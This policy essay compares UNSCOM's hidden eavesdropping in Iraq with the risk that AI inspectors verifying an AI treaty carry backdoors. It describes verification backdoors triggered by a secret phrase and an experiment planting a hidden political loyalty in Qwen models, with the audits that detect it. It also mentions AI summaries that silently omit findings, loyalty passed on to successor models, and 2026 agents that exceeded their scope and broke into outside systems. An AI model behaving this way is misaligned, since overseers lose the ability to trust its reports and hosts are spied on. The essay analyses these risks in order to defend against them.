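The technicians who maintained UNSCOM's camera relays built extra antennas into them. A company that supplied an AI inspector could similarly train an extra behaviour into the model. For example, the model might pass any laboratory whose code contained a certain odd phrase, which the company's government would give only to its own laboratories. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that rivals who develop verification tools together could plant "verification backdoors" of this kind and use them to feign compliance.

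In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested how well auditors can find a hidden loyalty. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an openly available Chinese model, to serve one politician. When a user held extreme views that could benefit the politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1 per cent of similar conversations about other politicians.

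Lamerton and Roger then questioned the models in five ways, collecting thirty replies each time. An auditor who did not know which politician the model served found nothing, even if he knew what kind of conversation triggered the loyalty. An auditor who knew the politician's name and asked directly exposed the loyalty in three to five replies out of thirty, depending on the model's size. When Lamerton and Roger mixed the planted examples with far more ordinary conversation, direct questions exposed the loyalty in at most one reply out of thirty.

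In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, questioning the model worked only when the questioner knew whom to suspect, as two governments checking an inspector would. But Lamerton and Roger also knew what they had planted, so they could tell a real admission from a false alarm. A real auditor would be less sure, and a government would probably also train its model to withstand questioning. Auditors who had the weights could also examine the model's internals, which the experiment did not try.

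Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor read random samples of 100 conversations from each training set and picked out planted examples even when they were rare, though less precisely. If 3 per cent of the conversations are planted, a sample of 100 has about a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. Simpler backdoors leave less evidence. Lamerton and Roger cite research showing that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. If those documents were among ten million, a random sample of 100 would include one about once in 400 tries.

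Both sides could therefore prevent a hidden function by reviewing how the supplier trained the inspector, including all the data, and having software read every document. Each side would also need evidence that the data it received were complete. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. But open development would also help a dishonest host rehearse against the inspector, so the two governments might prefer to show the training data only to each other.

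### Material that inspectors collect lawfully

American intelligence could learn about Saddam Hussein's bodyguards from the tapes Ekeus had approved without hiding anything from him. If American eavesdroppers happened to pick up something interesting, a senior intelligence official asked in Time, "are we supposed to put our fingers in our ears?" Another official told Gellman that ordinary army conversations were "part of the whole mosaic", because any one piece could help to make sense of others.

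Inspectors of AI development would collect many pieces of sensitive information. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues requires hosts to let the technical body's staff see all the data used in monitored training runs. Scher and colleagues note that these data may include personal and health information, banking records, trade secrets and classified material. Bucknall and colleagues point out that a visit to count chips could also reveal what security systems a data centre uses. Without any new access, an operator could use one AI system to check compliance and then run another over the same files to look for customers, weak defences, or employees who might be recruited as spies.

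American law shows how a government can do something similar legally. In a statement of February 26, 2026, opposing the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance, Anthropic said the US government could buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Powerful AI could assemble these records into a picture of any person's life. Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) adds that federal law does little to limit what the government does with data it can buy. The Spokesman-Review reports complaints from civil rights groups and Democratic members of Congress that agencies collecting foreign intelligence also sweep up information on Americans, and that language models would let the agencies exploit it faster and on a larger scale.

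A treaty would have to limit how operators use evidence as well as what they collect, and limits on use are hard to check once the evidence has left the host's building. If the evidence stayed there, the host could see each new question operators asked of it. Daley also wants the technical body to limit how long it keeps data and to test what information leaks when someone repeats questions or combines the answers with other sources. He concedes that no such safeguard can control what intelligence services infer from material they obtained elsewhere.

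### One state in control of the data

In March 1998 the NSA took over UNSCOM's recordings because it had better equipment and could spare inspectors the danger of carrying scanners. An AI inspectorate could come to depend on one country for equally good reasons, such as renting its computers and model from the country that has the best ones. The company that supplies them must obey that country's courts and security services. The government could order the company to hand over a copy of everything, and the inspectorate's director might never hear about it.

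The draft by Scher and colleagues avoids dependence on a single state by requiring the technical body to pass all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. Every 90 days each member sends the body an updated register of its large chip clusters, with their locations and, where available, serial numbers. The two countries would therefore have an up-to-date list of Brazil's large clusters, for example, while the draft guarantees Brazil nothing comparable. Challenge inspections need the agreement of a council that at first consists only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

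Both powers would probably insist on this. For everyone else, the result would resemble the Gateway debriefings in Bahrain, except that a treaty would require them.

To prevent any government from opening the inspection records alone, the inspectorate could leave them encrypted at the host's site and divide the key among five governments, so that any three could open them together. This would not protect the host from three allies, so negotiators would have to choose the five carefully.

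### A director who sees only part

After the NSA took over, Butler saw only edited reports, and neither he nor Ekeus learned of the antennas in the relays. Intelligence services routinely withhold information from each other. An American official told Gellman that the British had got no answer about the transmissions from Baghdad because "we don't tell the British everything".

The director of an AI inspectorate might depend on a daily summary that an AI system writes from the records of a thousand sites. If the system's operator instructed it to leave out certain findings and send them elsewhere, the summary would still look complete, and nobody would have to forge a document or lie to the director in person.

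Ordinary secrecy rules could produce the same result. Scher and colleagues suggest that their technical body might borrow a rule from intelligence services that recipients may not pass on information without permission from the agency that supplied it, and they note that this can apply even to oversight bodies. The rule would encourage governments to offer tips, but a supervisor who could not see a tip could not tell whether the inspectors were serving the treaty or the government that supplied the tip.

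To prevent this, the director's own staff would need the right to pick any summary at random and examine all the evidence behind it. UNSCOM's officials had no such right when they visited Fort Meade, where the NSA controlled what they saw.

### Fewer listeners and fewer witnesses

The British analysts found about 99 per cent of UNSCOM's eavesdropping tapes useless, and someone had to listen to all of them to find that out. If an inspectorate held 5,000 hours of similar recordings, an analyst listening for 1,600 hours a year would need about three years to find the 50 useful hours. A hundred copies of an AI system, listening no faster than a person, would get through all 5,000 hours in 50 hours.

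Computers had begun to remove this limit by 1998. According to Time, the NSA used supercomputers to pick out key words and discard irrelevant chatter. But a keyword search finds only what someone thought to look for, while a language model can also answer questions about meaning, such as which officers seem to distrust each other. The operator can also use the model to search the old tapes again with a new question every week. Most of a laboratory's records are already text and need no transcription. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on how AI helps authoritarian government, describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of sustaining surveillance.

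UNSCOM's secrets also came out because many people knew them. An American colonel on its staff quarrelled with the engineer who designed the relays. An Australian operator confided his doubts to Ritter, and officials in New York and Washington talked to reporters. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) observe in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need others to carry out their orders, and that advanced AI could remove this need. They expect AI systems to be able to develop weapons without human workers who might blow the whistle. AI analysts could likewise replace the couriers, translators and technicians who knew about UNSCOM's eavesdropping.

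Some witnesses would remain, because somebody has to give the AI systems their instructions. The NSA's automated boxes replaced the inspectors who carried scanners, but the Washington Post still reported on the boxes within ten months. Laws could also protect these witnesses. The draft by Scher and colleagues cancels contracts that forbid staff to report violations and offers informants asylum. But all its examples involve cheating by hosts, such as hidden chips and false declarations. An employee who found that the inspectorate itself was spying could report it only to the organisation he was accusing or to a member government, which might be the one that benefited.

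AI systems might refuse to take part in such misuse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes designing them to refuse to violate international agreements. According to the paper, this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research but may be extremely difficult for future ones. An operator who controlled the training could remove the refusal, so the other side would have to check that it was still there in the same way it would check for a hidden loyalty.

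### A lasting view of every rival

UNSCOM watched one country, but the operator of a worldwide inspectorate would watch every serious competitor at once. Under a treaty like the one Scher and colleagues propose, its files would show where every large cluster was and which methods each laboratory used in its monitored runs, and might also record where leading researchers worked. By comparing laboratories, the operator could see which method worked best and who was about to catch up. A state with secret access to all this could copy each rival's best ideas, and none of them could surprise it.

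*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that countries or companies at the technological frontier could turn a temporary lead into permanent dominance. Spying through AI inspectors would help the leader do that by giving it an early view of every challenger. The spying could also continue after the people who arranged it had gone, whereas UNSCOM's cameras stopped working when its staff left Iraq. Davidson and colleagues describe how the head of an AI company could have its AI systems make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and how that generation could do the same to its successors. If AI inspectors helped to build and test their replacements, a loyalty planted in one model could pass down in the same way.

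States could also use the inspectorate's findings to justify force. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows members to sabotage computers, seize chips or destroy data centres if they have credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. It treats such attacks as a last resort, requires a public statement naming the targets, and forbids using them as a pretext for regime change. Complaints about misuse would go to the council, where the United States and China could each block a decision. A state with a private view of its rivals' work could make an accusation that few others could check, and it would already know where to strike. Iraq's weapons plants were similarly exposed in December 1998, because UNSCOM had recorded which machines mattered most.

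This danger depends on strong assumptions. Davidson and colleagues write about coups and AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, so applying their argument to an inspectorate is an extrapolation. A stolen method would also be worth less to a state that obeyed the same limits on training as everyone else. The danger is greatest if the operator is cheating, or if the treaty requires monitoring but sets no limits.

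Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse a system that concentrates chips, monitors training and tracks researchers. They argue that the danger is greater without a treaty, because a private company might build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it. As safeguards, they propose multilateral control, narrow powers and openness. Their argument is persuasive only if superintelligence is a real prospect and the treaty would stop it. A treaty that only monitored AI development would create a central view of everyone's work without stopping the race to build superintelligence.

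An AI inspector could also overstep without anyone ordering it to. In 2026, AI agents under test at leading American developers exceeded their authorised scope, and some broke into outside organisations' systems. If an inspector did this inside a laboratory, the host could hardly tell an accident from espionage, and an operator caught spying could blame the software.

### Logs, repeats and rival inspectors

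A complete log would expose some of this misuse. In the demonstration in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, the software, which declares every outgoing message, also produced a report on a leak. The report identified the malicious instruction that caused the leak without repeating the secret, so a host could show such a report to outsiders. A device on the data centre's outside link, of the kind proposed in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, would provide a second record that the inspector's software could not alter.

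A log covers only the channels its designers knew about. A perfect log of UNSCOM's camera system would have shown only video pictures travelling to Baghdad, because the hidden antennas were not part of that system. A log also cannot show what a government does with a message it was entitled to receive.

The parties could also keep the evidence and an exact copy of the model sealed at the host's site, so that either side could later rerun the inspection and compare the results. This would catch an operator who had altered a verdict or given the director an incomplete one, but not a model with a hidden loyalty, which would give the same false answer every time.

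Auditors might catch an inspection model with a hidden loyalty by submitting the same code twice, once with the marks of an American laboratory and once with those of a Chinese one, and seeing whether the verdict changed. Lamerton and Roger ran a similar check on a model loyal to one politician, replacing that politician with four others. When the auditor already knew the politician and the trigger, the loyalty showed up in 18 per cent of replies about the real politician and in 4 to 8 per cent of replies about the others. An automated audit with less knowledge found no meaningful difference. Such a swap would probably catch a model that reacted to a country's name, but might miss one that reacted to an obscure phrase the auditors had not thought to change.

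The best protection against misuse by a single operator is for each side to run its own inspectors. Neither government could then keep the full findings to itself or quietly drop one, because the other would have the same evidence. UNSCOM had a similar safeguard until March 1998, while Israel, Britain and the United States all worked on the tapes. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend that armed forces buy their AI systems from several independent suppliers.

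However, having two inspectors exposes the host's secrets to both. The United States and China might accept this because each could punish the other's abuses at home. Countries that received both teams and sent out none could not punish abuses, so logs and a divided key would matter more to them than competition between the two powers.

### How far the Iraqi case applies

James Rubin of the State Department had an obvious reason to deny that UNSCOM was a precedent, but he had a point. Iraq had lost a war and could not refuse inspections, choose its inspectors or send its own to inspect American weapons sites in Nevada. The United States, which supplied much of UNSCOM's equipment, was also trying to overthrow Iraq's leader. In an agreement on AI, the United States and China would negotiate as equals, and either could leave the agreement.

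Countries that negotiate freely can write better rules. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, using sensors of an agreed resolution. Bucknall and colleagues note that the observed country may examine the plane before it takes off or insist on supplying its own. Iraq had no such rights over the U-2. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification research is one of the easier areas of AI safety for rivals to work on together.

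The American officials' reasoning could recur more easily than Iraq's circumstances. They thought the stakes were high and discovery was unlikely, and they did not want to depend on an international body. A government that expected AI to decide the balance of power could reason the same way about a treaty it had signed freely. Iraq is also a closer parallel for smaller countries than for the two powers. Scher and colleagues expect most states to join willingly but suggest sanctions against those that do not, and a state that accepted inspectors under that pressure would have little say over who they were.

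Nobody can say how common such misuse is, because only exposed cases can be counted. UNSCOM's case is known partly because so many people took part and because officials at the UN and in Washington were fighting over UNSCOM's future. A small operation inside a quieter inspectorate might have stayed secret. If outsiders discovered one secret operation in five, an inspectorate that had hosted three would still have no exposed cases about half the time, so the lack of published evidence against the IAEA is only weak evidence that nobody has misused it. If AI reduced the number of witnesses until outsiders discovered only one operation in twenty, that chance would rise to about 86 per cent.
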